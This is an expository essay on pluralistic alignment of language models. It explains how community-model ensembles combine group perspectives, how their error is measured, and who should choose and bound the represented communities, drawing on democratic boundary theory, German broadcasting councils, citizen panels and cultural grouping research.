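# Choosing and bounding the communities that a pluralistic model ensemble represents

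## How a community ensemble works and where groups enter it

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of artificial intelligence research that deals with questions on which people disagree for good reasons, such as euthanasia or the limits of free speech. It responds to a known weakness of large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers commonly train these models on human ratings of their answers, and pooling everybody's ratings pushes a model towards a single averaged preference.

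A community ensemble, one proposed remedy, joins a main language model to several smaller ones called community models. Each community model gives the views of one community, such as readers of conservative news or the people of one continent. The main model uses their outputs to write the answer that the user sees. Someone has to choose the pool, which is the list of communities that have a model.

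A medical example shows why the choice of communities matters. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested an ensemble on health situations in which people's values conflict, including "donating a kidney when i have only one". The ensemble's six community models were built from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Its answer recommended professional medical advice and mentioned the donor's health and the legal and ethical implications, but left out personal autonomy and religious belief. The researchers checked the six models' comments and found that none had raised either point, so the main model had not dropped them. All six communities came from political media and none from a religious tradition. A model simply instructed to reflect diverse values did mention religious and cultural beliefs about the body.

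The kidney question fits a wider pattern. With the chat-tuned version of each of eight main models, the plain instruction covered more of the relevant values than the ensemble did; for ChatGPT, it covered 32% and the ensemble 18%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which checks answers sentence by sentence and so favours long ones. The ensemble's answers with ChatGPT ran to about five sentences, and the plain instruction's to nearly twelve. Length does not explain the kidney case, though, because the points missing from the ensemble's answer were also missing from the comments.

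### Three meanings of a pluralistic answer

Whether a pool is good depends on what the system is for. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for the field, distinguishes three aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

In the Overton mode, the system gives one answer that covers the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add their own safety restrictions. On the streets question, a good Overton answer would set out the case for expanding broadly,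 for expanding with exemptions, and for keeping car access as it is.

In the steerable mode, the user names a view and the system answers from it. The view can be that of a culture or a school of philosophy, or it can be a single value. For example, a user might ask for an answer that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility, and the response is judged by whether it follows from that priority.

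In the distributional mode, the system reproduces how common each answer is in a stated group of people, the reference population. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the system should produce those answers in those proportions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives a real target from an American survey question on whether the federal government should spend more on education. Of the respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done.

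Success in one mode is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, an answer that lists all three positions on car-free streets can be a perfect Overton answer without giving any information about the 50-30-20 split.

Each definition requires a choice about which people to represent before anyone builds a model. The phrase "significant parts of the population" assumes that a population has already been chosen. Steering requires deciding which attributes a user may ask for, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to disallow some, such as hate speech. For the distributional mode, they ask who the target population of a general-purpose system like ChatGPT would be, and leave the question open. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, subject experts and historically marginalised groups as candidates. These groups would answer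 many questions differently. The same paper warns that existing opinion distributions partly reflect social inequality, so a system that copies them faithfully may also copy the exclusions.

### From a community's texts to a combined answer

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the community ensemble in its present form. Its system has since been beaten in the Overton mode by a single small model, trained in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), and in all three modes by the system in *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The community ensemble is still the easiest design for studying the choice of communities, because each community has its own model, which an operator can add, remove or reweight without retraining the rest.

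Feng and colleagues start with one base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. They make a copy for each community and fine-tune it by briefly continuing its training on texts from that community alone. Each community model is trained to predict the next word, so it picks up what people in the community write and how they write it. The researchers do not ask community members any questions as part of this procedure.

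When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment of up to a few hundred words. The next step depends on the mode.

For an Overton answer, the main model receives the question together with all the comments and summarises them. Feng and colleagues give an example about taking down 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for harassment and conspiracy theories. One community model's comment was that the owners of a private platform may remove what they like. Another's was that a shutdown could drive users to more hidden places. A third's was that people had used the board to organise help after natural disasters, and that any decision should follow established legal procedures. The final answer included the owners' discretion and the risk that a shutdown would backfire, but left out the disaster relief and the legal procedures. It also cited the First Amendment, as one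 of the comments had, although the question named no country.

Losses of this kind are normal. Feng and colleagues tested several main models and found that, on average, 51.2% of comments were reflected somewhere in the final answer. About a third of the sentences in the final answers did not follow from any comment and came from the main model itself.

For a steerable answer, the main model reads the comments, picks the one that best reflects the view the user named, and bases its response on that comment alone.

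The distributional mode involves some arithmetic. The main model answers the question once for each community, having read only that community's comment, and each time the system records the probability that the main model gives to every possible answer. Call the result for community *i* the distribution dᵢ. The system then takes a weighted average:

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here wᵢ is the group weight, community *i*'s share of influence on the combined answer, and the weights add up to 1. Feng and colleagues suggest setting them from population figures, for example the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. In their experiments they used equal weights by default.

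The distribution dᵢ shows how the main model spreads probability after reading one comment, not how opinion is spread within a community. If a third of the community dissents, dᵢ reflects this only if the comment mentions the dissent or the main model already allows for it.

### Measuring the gap between a system and a population

To score a distributional answer, researchers need a number for how far the system's distribution lies from the survey's. Feng and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the two distributions P and Q, and average them to get a midpoint M. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, written KL, then measures how far each lies from M: for every answer, multiply its probability by the logarithm of that probability divided by the midpoint's probability, and add up the results. The distance is the square root of the average of the two divergences:

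distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they have no answer in common.

An invented town votes yes or no on a proposal. Group A makes up 60% of the residents, and 90% of its members say yes. Group B makes up the other 40%, and 40% of its members say yes. The town is then 70% in favour (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4). An ensemble with accurate models of both groups and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 also gives 70%, so its distance from the town is 0.

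If the pool leaves out group B, the ensemble's answer is 90% yes, and the midpoint between that and the town's 70% is 80%. The divergence from the midpoint is 0.041 for the town and 0.053 for the ensemble. These average 0.047, and the distance is the square root of that average, 0.216. If the pool contains both groups but gives them equal weight, the ensemble's answer is 65% yes and the distance is only 0.045. In this town, leaving out a group produces an error nearly five times as large as weighting the groups wrongly, and no choice of weights can correct it because the pool contains nothing from group B.

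On poll questions from many countries, the untuned version of Llama 2 13B, a mid-sized open model, had an average distance from the national results of 0.329 on its own and 0.274 with six community models. Such figures are comparable only if they use the same logarithm base and the same quantity. Some authors report the divergence without taking its square root, and Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which they use.

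A small distance between the predicted and actual distributions can also hide an omission. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group's members split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, while the system predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it leaves out the answer that one member in ten chose.

### What each mode needs from the pool

An Overton answer needs coverage, which means that at least one community's model should raise each reasonable view. Frequencies do not matter, and neither does overlap between communities. The main model can sometimes fill a gap in the pool with material of its own, but the kidney case shows that it does not do so reliably. A longer list of communities is not enough either. In the health tests of Shetty and colleagues, the six comments together covered about 48% of the relevant values, whereas the finished answers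 of the chat-tuned models covered between 15% and 25%. The sentence-by-sentence scoring favors the comments, because six comments contain many more sentences than one answer. When the researchers replaced the community models with ten copies of a model playing roles such as patient or community health worker, the comments' coverage rose only to 49%.

A system can always increase its coverage by listing more views, including ones that hardly anyone holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore measure coverage alongside validity, the share of the views in an answer that people in the reference population support.

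The steerable mode can work with a pool that has many gaps, as long as the pool includes the group the user names and that group's model is faithful. If the group is missing, the system does not report it. Feng and colleagues use a prompt to select the comment that best reflects the requested attribute, with no "none of them" option, so the system falls back on the closest available group. Their results are consistent with this. When they steered the ensemble towards American demographic groups, the largest gain was for political party, the attribute they had built the pool around.

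A community model's faithfulness to its group is hard to establish. A model that changes its answer when given a group's name may be following a stereotype, and the only way to find out is to compare its answers with what members of the group say. Jo calls the belief that each community model represents its population well "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption".

The distributional mode inherits that assumption and adds two more. The weighted average gives a population's opinion only if the communities form a partition, meaning that everyone belongs to exactly one of them, and each weight equals that community's share of the population. Six communities drawn from news and social media are far from a partition, because one person can read right-leaning news and post in a left-leaning forum, and many people do neither.

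A correct overall percentage does not show that the percentages for each group are correct. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A system that swaps the two groups' opinions still reports the correct overall figure of 50%, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

### The decisions inside the design

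Anyone who builds a community ensemble settles at least six matters, whether or not they notice doing so.

- Who chooses the communities. For the 2024 system the researchers did, and mostly by reusing collections of text that already existed.
- What kind of group a community is. Feng and colleagues used political leaning by default and also tried continents. Religions, age groups and online subcultures are equally possible.
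- How finely to divide the population, or granularity. Computing cost is a weak constraint: by Feng and colleagues' estimate, a seven-billion-parameter community model adds under 2% to the cost of running a main model with 405 billion. Evidence is a stronger one, since each further division leaves fewer survey respondents in each group to check the model against.
- How much each community counts. Equal weights are a choice too, and so is applying one set of weights to every question.
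- Whom to leave out. Feng and colleagues warn that hateful fringe communities might seek representation and that operators should not include models engineered for malicious purposes. They do not supply a test for telling which those are. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) proposes that whoever excludes a claim should record what it was, the reason for excluding it and who had the authority to decide.
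- How the list can change. Adding a community model is technically simple. Who may demand one, and who hears an appeal from a community that did not get one, are matters that the software leaves open.

The decisions also affect one another. If all communities have equal weight, an operator who splits one into two increases its combined influence, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

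## Who chooses the groups

Feng and colleagues picked the communities for their 2024 ensemble themselves. A vote cannot settle which communities belong on the list, because someone must first decide who may vote. If a developer polls only the communities already on its list, those communities will be voting on their own inclusion. If it polls "everyone", it still has to decide whether that means its users, the residents of one country, or also people who never use the system but are affected by it.

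Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956, "The people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." Frederick Whelan, the political scientist who named the problem in 1983, argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so the group has to exist first. As Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, handing the task to another democratic body doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then choose the voters for that body, and so on without end.

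Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, uses Northern Ireland to show how the problem arises in practice. A referendum there, or in the United Kingdom as a whole, could approve the present border. An Irish nationalist would reject the result, because the border determined who got to vote. A nationalist and a unionist can both be committed democrats and still disagree about which people should decide.

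### All affected or all subjected

Theorists have offered two main rules for deciding who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. Its defenders point to cases where affected people have no say, such as women governed by parliaments that denied them the vote, and people living just across the border from another country's nuclear power station. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) reports that many defenders apply the principle to companies as well as governments. On that reading, it covers an AI developer. A religious user who asks about kidney donation has an interest in whether the pool contains any religious community, and so has a claim to a say in which communities it includes.

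The strongest objection to the all-affected principle is that having a stake in a decision does not give someone the right to make it. Job candidates have more at stake than anyone else, as Miller points out, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand fair consideration. Similarly, a community can have a model in the ensemble's pool, so that the system considers its views, without having a vote on who else is included. The all-affected principle is therefore a better guide to which communities to include than to who should choose them.

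The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, even as a guide to the list. Robert Goodin, whose argument Song (2012) sets out in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, pointed out that it is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. His solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. That is practically everyone in the world, which does not help a developer who needs a list of six or twenty communities. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, in which harm to people's important interests from a decision they have no influence over is a reason to investigate. A developer could run this check on a draft list without having to include everyone who might be affected.

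Critics also complain that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. A state could not realistically do this, but an ensemble's operator could quite easily consult different communities on different questions. Someone would still have to decide which communities each question affects. Keeping the same group together also has an advantage. Miller argues that people who lose one vote can expect to win others if the membership is stable and the same majority does not win every time.

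The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a body's decisions bind, usually under threat of force. It is justified by personal autonomy, since a vote offers some protection against domination by those who make the rules. A person who can close a chatbot and ignore its answer is not subject to it in this sense, but someone whose court or hospital relies on the same system may well be.

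Miller prefers this principle to the other but finds a serious gap in it, because it assumes that whom the body governs, and on which questions, is already settled. Both are among the questions in dispute when choosing a list of communities. A developer that sells its system only in the United States has already decided, for commercial reasons, whom the system can bind. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that nobody has yet shown that a developer coerces users by choosing an AI's values. The argument for giving those users a vote depends partly on this claim.

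*Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that no single principle will work everywhere, and that who should decide depends on a practice's purpose and on what is feasible. This approach is sensible for ensembles too. If a city commissions an ensemble to report its residents' opinions, the residents have an obvious claim to decide how it groups them. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't come with a defined public, so it is much less clear who should choose the groups.

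### The developer and the available data

Steingrüber and Baum warn against confusing a training technique with a way of deciding what values to train for. Either experts or the public could write a model's principles. Either could also choose the communities in an ensemble, since its software will accept a list from anyone.

In practice, the developer usually chooses the communities. The developer knows which community models it can build, can correct mistakes quickly, and is the obvious party to blame for a bad list. It can also consult specialists in ethics or sociology. Deferring to those specialists would be easy to justify if anyone could prove which values were correct. Because reasonable people disagree about values, Steingrüber and Baum see a "justificatory gap", which supporters of public participation hope to fill by giving people a say. They do not assume that the public would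 do better than experts. Biased experts may disadvantage some groups, but people also sometimes vote against their own interests.

The argument against letting developers choose the groups is that their own outlook shapes the result and outsiders have little power to change it. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, quote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human ratings, which described alignment to "a specific human reference group for a specific application". OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the model reflected their own preferences and those of the people they had hired to rate answers, but acknowledging this gave nobody else any influence over the choice.

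Often the available text determines which groups are included, more than any deliberate choice by the developer. Community models need text to train on, and the easiest text to get is text that someone has already collected. A political forum accumulates text as people use it, but a congregation that meets every week and writes little online does not. A list put together this way can leave out religion even if nobody decided that religion was unimportant.

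Developers have recruited human raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The preferences that count are therefore those of the people available on these platforms. Recruiting a more varied group may not be enough, because raters under pressure tend to give the answers they think the client wants, according to research that Peter and Devlin review.

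A list of communities that exactly matches the available text collections is a sign that data availability determined the choice. Another sign is that the developer cannot name any community it considered and rejected.

### The state: German broadcasting councils

A legislature can also write the list into law. Germany does this for public broadcasting, where councils drawn from different parts of society supervise the broadcasters. ZDF, a national television broadcaster, operates under a treaty between the sixteen federal states. Its Television Council sets programme guidelines, approves the budget and elects the director general. Before 2014, the treaty divided the council's 77 seats like this:

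| Seats | Group | Who picked the members |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | State governments (16) and the federal government (3) | Those governments |
| 12 | Political parties, by strength in the federal parliament | The parties |
| 5 | Recognised religious communities | The communities |
| 25 | Named associations, such as trade unions, employers and charities | State premiers, from three candidates proposed by each association |
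| 16 | Loosely described areas of society | State premiers, directly |

Two state governments challenged this arrangement, arguing that it gave politicians too much influence. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014*, largely agreed. It counted 34 members, about 44% of the council, as part of the state or close to it. Of these, 31 came from governments and parties, and three came from local government but held association seats. The Court limited such members to one third of the council, so that there would be at least two members independent of the state for each of them. It applied the same limit to committees because they make much of the council's real decisions.

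The Court also ruled that premiers could no longer freely choose who filled the independent seats, and could refuse a group's nominee only for specific legal reasons. Ministers, members of parliament and leading party officials could not take these seats, even if an association nominated them. The Court required that members be protected from instructions and arbitrary dismissal, and that the public have access to basic information about the council's membership and work.

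For anyone drawing up a list of communities, the most useful part of the judgment describes two problems with such lists. The Court observed that the largest association in each field tends to get the seat, so smaller groups with different views go unheard. A list fixed in a treaty is also hard to change, and the Court warned of its "petrification". For example, only the two main Christian churches and the Central Council of Jews held religious seats, according to a document published by Berlin's state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin.

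The Court left the remedy to the legislature but insisted on some way to renew the list. It suggested either a duty to review the list regularly or a set of seats that associations could apply for, with parliaments choosing among the applicants every term. It also said that smaller groups should take turns. Doerr notes in *The Federal Constitutional Court's ZDF Ruling and Its Consequences* that the Court's reasoning also binds Germany's other public broadcasters. The states then drafted a new treaty, which the civil liberties group Humanistische Union criticised in *Mainz* for still leaving the councils too close to the state.

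The German system improves on a developer's private choice because the list is public and a court can strike it down. But governments have an interest in who supervises the news, and they would have a similar one in whose opinions a widely used AI system repeats. A national legislature also has no obvious authority over a list that serves users in other countries. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) leaves open whether individuals or states should be represented when people choose principles for AI.

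The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that no set of associations can mirror society, partly because some interests are hard to organise. It could accept this because members of a broadcasting council, such as trade unionists, are supposed to look after the general public, including people whom no association represents, rather than act as delegates. A community model has no such duty to outsiders, so a gap in the list of groups does more damage in an ensemble than on a broadcasting council, unless the main model or a human supervisor is responsible for noticing who is missing.

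### A panel drawn by lot

A developer or government could instead ask a group of ordinary people, chosen at random, to draw up the list. In the panels that *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes, the organiser supplies a question and a "constituent population", and a representative sample of that population studies the question, deliberates and produces a decision. A lottery can reach people who don't belong to any association or post in any forum.

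A panel still has the boundary problem, because someone must choose the population before drawing the sample. Conitzer and colleagues likewise start by assuming a "stakeholder population" of people whom an AI system will affect. Their suggested ways to consult it include representative panels and elected or delegated representatives.

Random selection can also leave out small groups. If a religious minority makes up 1% of a country and an organiser draws 100 people at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the minority is about 37% (0.99^100). The organiser can prevent this by reserving places for the minority, but its members may still lose every vote. The organiser also has to decide which minorities get reserved places, which is very close to the question the panel was supposed to answer.

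Supporters sometimes cite Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that a large group is also more likely to be right. If each member has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, and all judge independently, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Steingrüber and Baum object that a panel of experts could claim the same benefit, and that applying the theorem to AI values assumes there is a correct answer. Real voters also influence one another, so they don't judge independently. The theorem is thus a weak reason to prefer a public panel to an expert one, and the better reason is that the public has to live with the result.

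A panel's influence depends on what happens to its decision, and Ovadya and colleagues distinguish several levels of power. At the lowest level with any public role, the company picks the question and interprets the panel's advice as it likes. At the next level, the panel's list takes effect unless the company rejects it under rules set in advance. Above that, the list is binding, and at a higher level still, certain events automatically trigger a new panel. At the top, the public bodies also control when and how panels meet. Most experiments so far have been near the bottom. For example, Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles after its Collective Constitutional AI exercise. It is misleading for a company to call its list democratic if it chose both the population and the question and could ignore the answer.

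### Communities that constitute themselves

Communities can also come forward on their own. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public participation in AI, built a platform for this and describes it in *Community Models*. Each model on the platform is an assistant that follows rules its community has agreed on. Unlike the community models in an ensemble, it is not trained to imitate how the community's members write.

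Members propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. Software then groups members who vote alike and keeps only the principles with high support in every group. For example, if a community has one opinion group of 80 people and another of 20, a principle supported by 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one has 76% support overall. It would easily win an ordinary vote, but it fails on this platform because too few people in the smaller group support it. The surviving principles form a constitution. When a user asks a question, the model checks the question against the constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the principles and revises it.

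CIP reports on three communities in detail. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that worked in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain AI policy with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. The Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison sentences, wanted somewhere to ask questions that might be risky to ask elsewhere. Therapists employed by parole departments can tell parole officers what they hear, so the group's constitution includes an instruction to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer.

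The Second Life case is the best argument for letting communities define themselves. According to the group's entry in the *Community Model Library*, its members had tried Claude and ChatGPT and received standard advice much like the parole department's. CIP believes an outside panel of experts would probably have missed the need. CIP reports no comparison with such a panel, but the example is persuasive because others can easily overlook a danger that is obvious to someone on parole.

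All three communities finished their constitutions and got working models, but made little use of the models. CIP gives no usage figures, but it attributes the low use to people being able to get what they needed from an ordinary chatbot by writing a better prompt. Participants also found it easier to agree on broad values such as fairness than to say what a model should do differently. CIP now recommends the approach for systems that individuals cannot adjust, such as those used in school tutoring, hospital triage or court case management. The all-subjected principle also gives people the clearest claim to a say in these settings.

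Self-organisation leaves two problems for a shared ensemble. First, somebody still has to choose among the communities that come forward. Besides models for the three communities above, the twenty in the public library include one for an interfaith group, a default model for testing, one based on quotations from the film director Werner Herzog and another meant to "make life a bit more surreal". That variety is harmless when each model serves its own users, but it would matter a great deal if every model had an equal share in a common answer. Second, groups with time, internet access and an organiser are more likely to come forward than groups without them.

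The other problem is that a community may define itself unfairly. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought every people should decide for itself who belongs to it. The political scientist Robert Dahl answered, in a passage Song quotes, that the American South was undemocratic towards the Black people it kept from voting, whatever white Southerners thought. The same objection would apply to a religious community whose men write the constitution without its women. The platform's voting rule protects minorities who take part, but not people who were never invited.

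### Giving reasons for every choice

Deciding who chooses the groups leaves other questions open. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, separates two levels of decision. At the first, developers decide what values are and how to build them into a system. At the second, someone must decide who has the authority to make those decisions and by what process. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* develops this distinction into a framework called COMAL (criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy).

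The first four letters name things that a developer has to choose, and Feng and colleagues' ensemble shows how much each one covers:

- Criteria are what counts as a value. The ensemble treats whatever a community tends to write as its outlook. A developer could instead start from a psychological theory of basic values.
- Origin is the set of people who supply the values. Here they are mostly the writers of political news and social media posts.
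- Measurement is how the developer finds out what those people value. Feng and colleagues collect texts, whereas others ask people to compare answers or write principles.
- Aggregation is how the system combines the results and handles conflict. In the ensemble this varies with the mode.

Each of the four choices must be legitimate in its own right. Even if a fair panel had picked the communities, for example, that would not justify learning their views from social media posts, which the most active members write. In the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh complains that developers usually make these choices on unstated assumptions, so some of the choices look rather random. This risks what she calls pluralistic value-washing, in which a system is advertised as having many perspectives while one set of values still controls the outcome.

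Kasirzadeh thinks insisting on one correct set of choices would contradict pluralism, and she does not offer one. She proposes "value cards", documents that would record how a system handles each part of the framework. A card cannot make a bad reason good, but if the honest entry under "origin" is "we already had this data", readers can at least see that and object.

### A provisional list

A demand for reasons can go on forever, and so can the search for a first electorate to choose the groups. The most practical response is for someone to publish a list without waiting for a starting point that needs no further authority, admit that the list is provisional, and give the people it affects real power to change it.

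Arrhenius's distinction between democracy as an ideal and democracy as a procedure helps justify this. On his view, the all-affected principle can be a sound ideal even if no one could hold an election under it. An operator can use it to judge that one list is better than another, and revise accordingly, without claiming that the first list came from a proper vote. Song mentions the related idea that even if people do not all get equal votes, they might have an equal right to help decide what kind of say each of them gets.

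An imperfect initial list of communities is acceptable if it can be revised, but this leaves open who may demand a revision. If only communities that already have a model can do so, those left out cannot challenge the list. If anyone can, well-organised campaigns will have an advantage, and the operator will need some way to tell a neglected community from a few people with good publicity. Appeal procedures can make these decisions more open, but someone must still set them up and appoint the people who hear appeals.

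Constant revision also causes problems. Miller argues that a democracy needs a fairly stable people to make coherent decisions over time, and that keeping every boundary permanently in dispute would undermine this. An ensemble whose list changed every month could give different answers to the same question even though nobody's opinion had changed. If the list changes too rarely, it becomes outdated, as the ZDF council's did. The governments of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg challenged that list in court, and each already had a seat on the council.

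## What kind of group to use: nations, religions, demographics or subcultures

A list of communities could include Brazilians, Catholics, women over 60, the users of a parenting forum and nurses. Nurses share duties and training, while women over 60 may share little beyond their sex and age group. The kind of group affects how much its members are likely to agree and whose words a developer can use to model them.

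### Social groups, aggregates and associations

In *Five Faces of Oppression*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2014) distinguishes three things that people commonly call groups. An aggregate is any set of people who share an attribute, such as eye colour or the street they live on. An association is an organisation that people set up and join, such as a club, union or political party. A social group consists of people whose practices or way of life differ from those of at least one other group, and who feel an affinity with one another as a result.

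People choose to join most associations, but they usually find themselves already in a social group, and belonging to it shapes how they reason and judge. Outsiders can also impose membership. In Young's example, the authorities in Vichy France marked out Jews who were so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity. Only afterwards did these people come to see themselves as a group.

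The philosopher George Sher, whom Young quotes, treats all groups as aggregates. He argues that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so giving special attention to the most visible ones is favouritism. Developers face a similar problem, because they can create endless aggregates by combining survey columns. Young replies that a common history and a sense of identity set some groups apart. That shared history and identity give a developer a reason to expect members of a social group to see some questions alike, though they don't guarantee it.

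Young counts religious groups as social groups but a church as an association, so "Catholics" and "the Catholic Church" are different entries on a list of communities. A model trained on bishops' statements would produce answers opposing contraception, while one that matched surveys of Catholics in many countries would mostly produce answers accepting it.

*Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* objects that Young's categories are arbitrary and that she treats some groups as having a fixed essence. Her examples give this some support, since she includes old people among the oppressed groups even though they probably don't share a way of life. Her distinction is still useful for a developer, who needs to know whether a label refers to an organisation, a shared identity or a category on a form.

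In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker warns against assuming that a named category is a group. He uses the term "groupism" for the mistake of treating nations, races or ethnic groups as uniform blocs with clear borders and common purposes. Members of a group, in his sense, recognise one another, feel solidarity and can act together. A category is only a label that might become the basis for such a group. He regards the standard American labels "Asian American", "white", "Native American" and "Latino" as categories that officials and political entrepreneurs keep in use, but makes a partial exception for African Americans.

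Brubaker did fieldwork in Cluj, a Romanian city with a large Hungarian minority. Politicians there fought over nationality for years after communism fell, but he found that residents' sense of belonging to opposing groups was generally low. A model trained on the politicians' speeches would have exaggerated the division. Community models in general run this risk, because parties, churches and newspapers write much of the text that developers can use to model a group. Brubaker points out that such organisations vary enormously in how well they represent the people they claim to speak for. Their leaders can also help create a united group by talking as if one already existed. An AI system that regularly reported "the Hungarian view" might have the same effect.

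The table compares six kinds of group that a developer might use.

| Kind of group | What fixes its border | Source of texts or answers | Whom it tends to misdescribe | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Citizenship or residence | National surveys, local websites, local raters | Regional and ethnic minorities | One national norm where residents disagree |
| Language | Ability to use it, with blurred edges between dialects | Web text, translated questions | People who share a language but not a way of life | Fluent answers with another country's assumptions |
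| Religion | Upbringing, self-description or formal membership | Scripture, clergy's rulings, survey answers | Lay members and smaller schools | Official doctrine where believers are divided |
| Demographic category | An answer on a form | Survey responses, raters' profiles | Anyone untypical of the category | Near-identical models, or stereotyped differences |
| Online community | An account, a subscription or a habit of posting | Posts and comments | Silent readers and people offline | A few accounts wrote most of the text |
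| Professional role | A licence, an appointment or a set of duties | Codes of conduct, guidelines, interviews | Dissenting practitioners and the people they serve | Every role repeats the institution's policy |

### Languages

Researchers have mostly used language to stand for culture. *CultureMine* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 378 papers on language technology and culture. The main proxy was language in 72.8% of them and a country or region in 22.2%. Only 5% used anything else, such as a religion or a subculture.

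These figures reflect what researchers usually do and don't measure what works. The papers came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, whose authors have good reasons to sort their data by language. Coverage was also uneven. Among papers that studied ten or fewer languages, over half included English and about a third included Chinese, while all but nine of the 113 languages appeared fewer than 20 times.

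A shared language is weak evidence of shared values. English speakers in Lagos, Mumbai and Dallas can read the same answer and disagree with it for different reasons. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that wide language coverage and cultural competence often diverge. One finding in the review is that a model's multilingual ability does not reliably predict how well its answers match the values of different cultures.

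A test translated from English may keep the original's assumptions about school curricula or common knowledge, so a model can pass it in Danish without knowing much about Denmark. Bagheri Nezhad reviews research in which some models' rankings changed when only the culturally sensitive questions in a translated test counted. Data from native Danish speakers was also more useful than automatic translations for testing knowledge of Danish culture.

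Language still matters for how an answer is worded, including its idioms and formality. It can also reveal communities that a national label hides, such as Javanese and Sundanese speakers in Indonesia. A shared language is a good reason to look for a distinct community, but a developer needs other evidence before assuming that its speakers share an outlook.

### Countries

Countries have clearer borders than languages, and a recent experiment gives some support for grouping people by country. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a dinner guest in India might be expected to wait for the host but want to start while the food is hot. Language models had to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared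 with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender.

Those percentages describe language models, which may have learned stereotypes. The models were more likely to set custom aside in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones, and Borah and colleagues caution against treating this difference as a fact about the countries.

They therefore also recruited 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and collected 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios. Participants reported what they would do and what they thought was socially appropriate. The country where the scene took place was the strongest predictor of whether participants followed the custom. The participant's own country and the distance between the two countries came next, while age and gender had no significant effect.

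The strongest predictor was where the dinner took place, not where the participant came from, so this result doesn't show that nationality determines people's views. People from all five countries may have agreed that customs matter more in some places than in others. For an ensemble, knowing where a user's problem arises can therefore be more useful than knowing the user's nationality.

Borah and colleagues also found that participants agreed least when judging scenes in their own country. They measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more popular option, so a 70-30 split scores 0.70. They suggest that people see more variety in their own society and apply simpler ideas to unfamiliar ones. If so, outsiders' agreement about a country may reflect a shared stereotype. A developer who asks foreigners to check a community model of India could get a confident and consistent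 answer that Indians would dispute.

Anthropologists have a deeper objection to using countries. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 tests of cultural ability in AI and criticised treating nation states as cultures and individual raters as representatives of a whole culture. Anthropology long ago moved away from describing a culture as a list of traits, and many anthropologists now study it as something people practise, argue over and change, often in ways that depend on the situation. On this view, a better questionnaire would not fix a national model, because the model would still present one moment's average as the nation's character.

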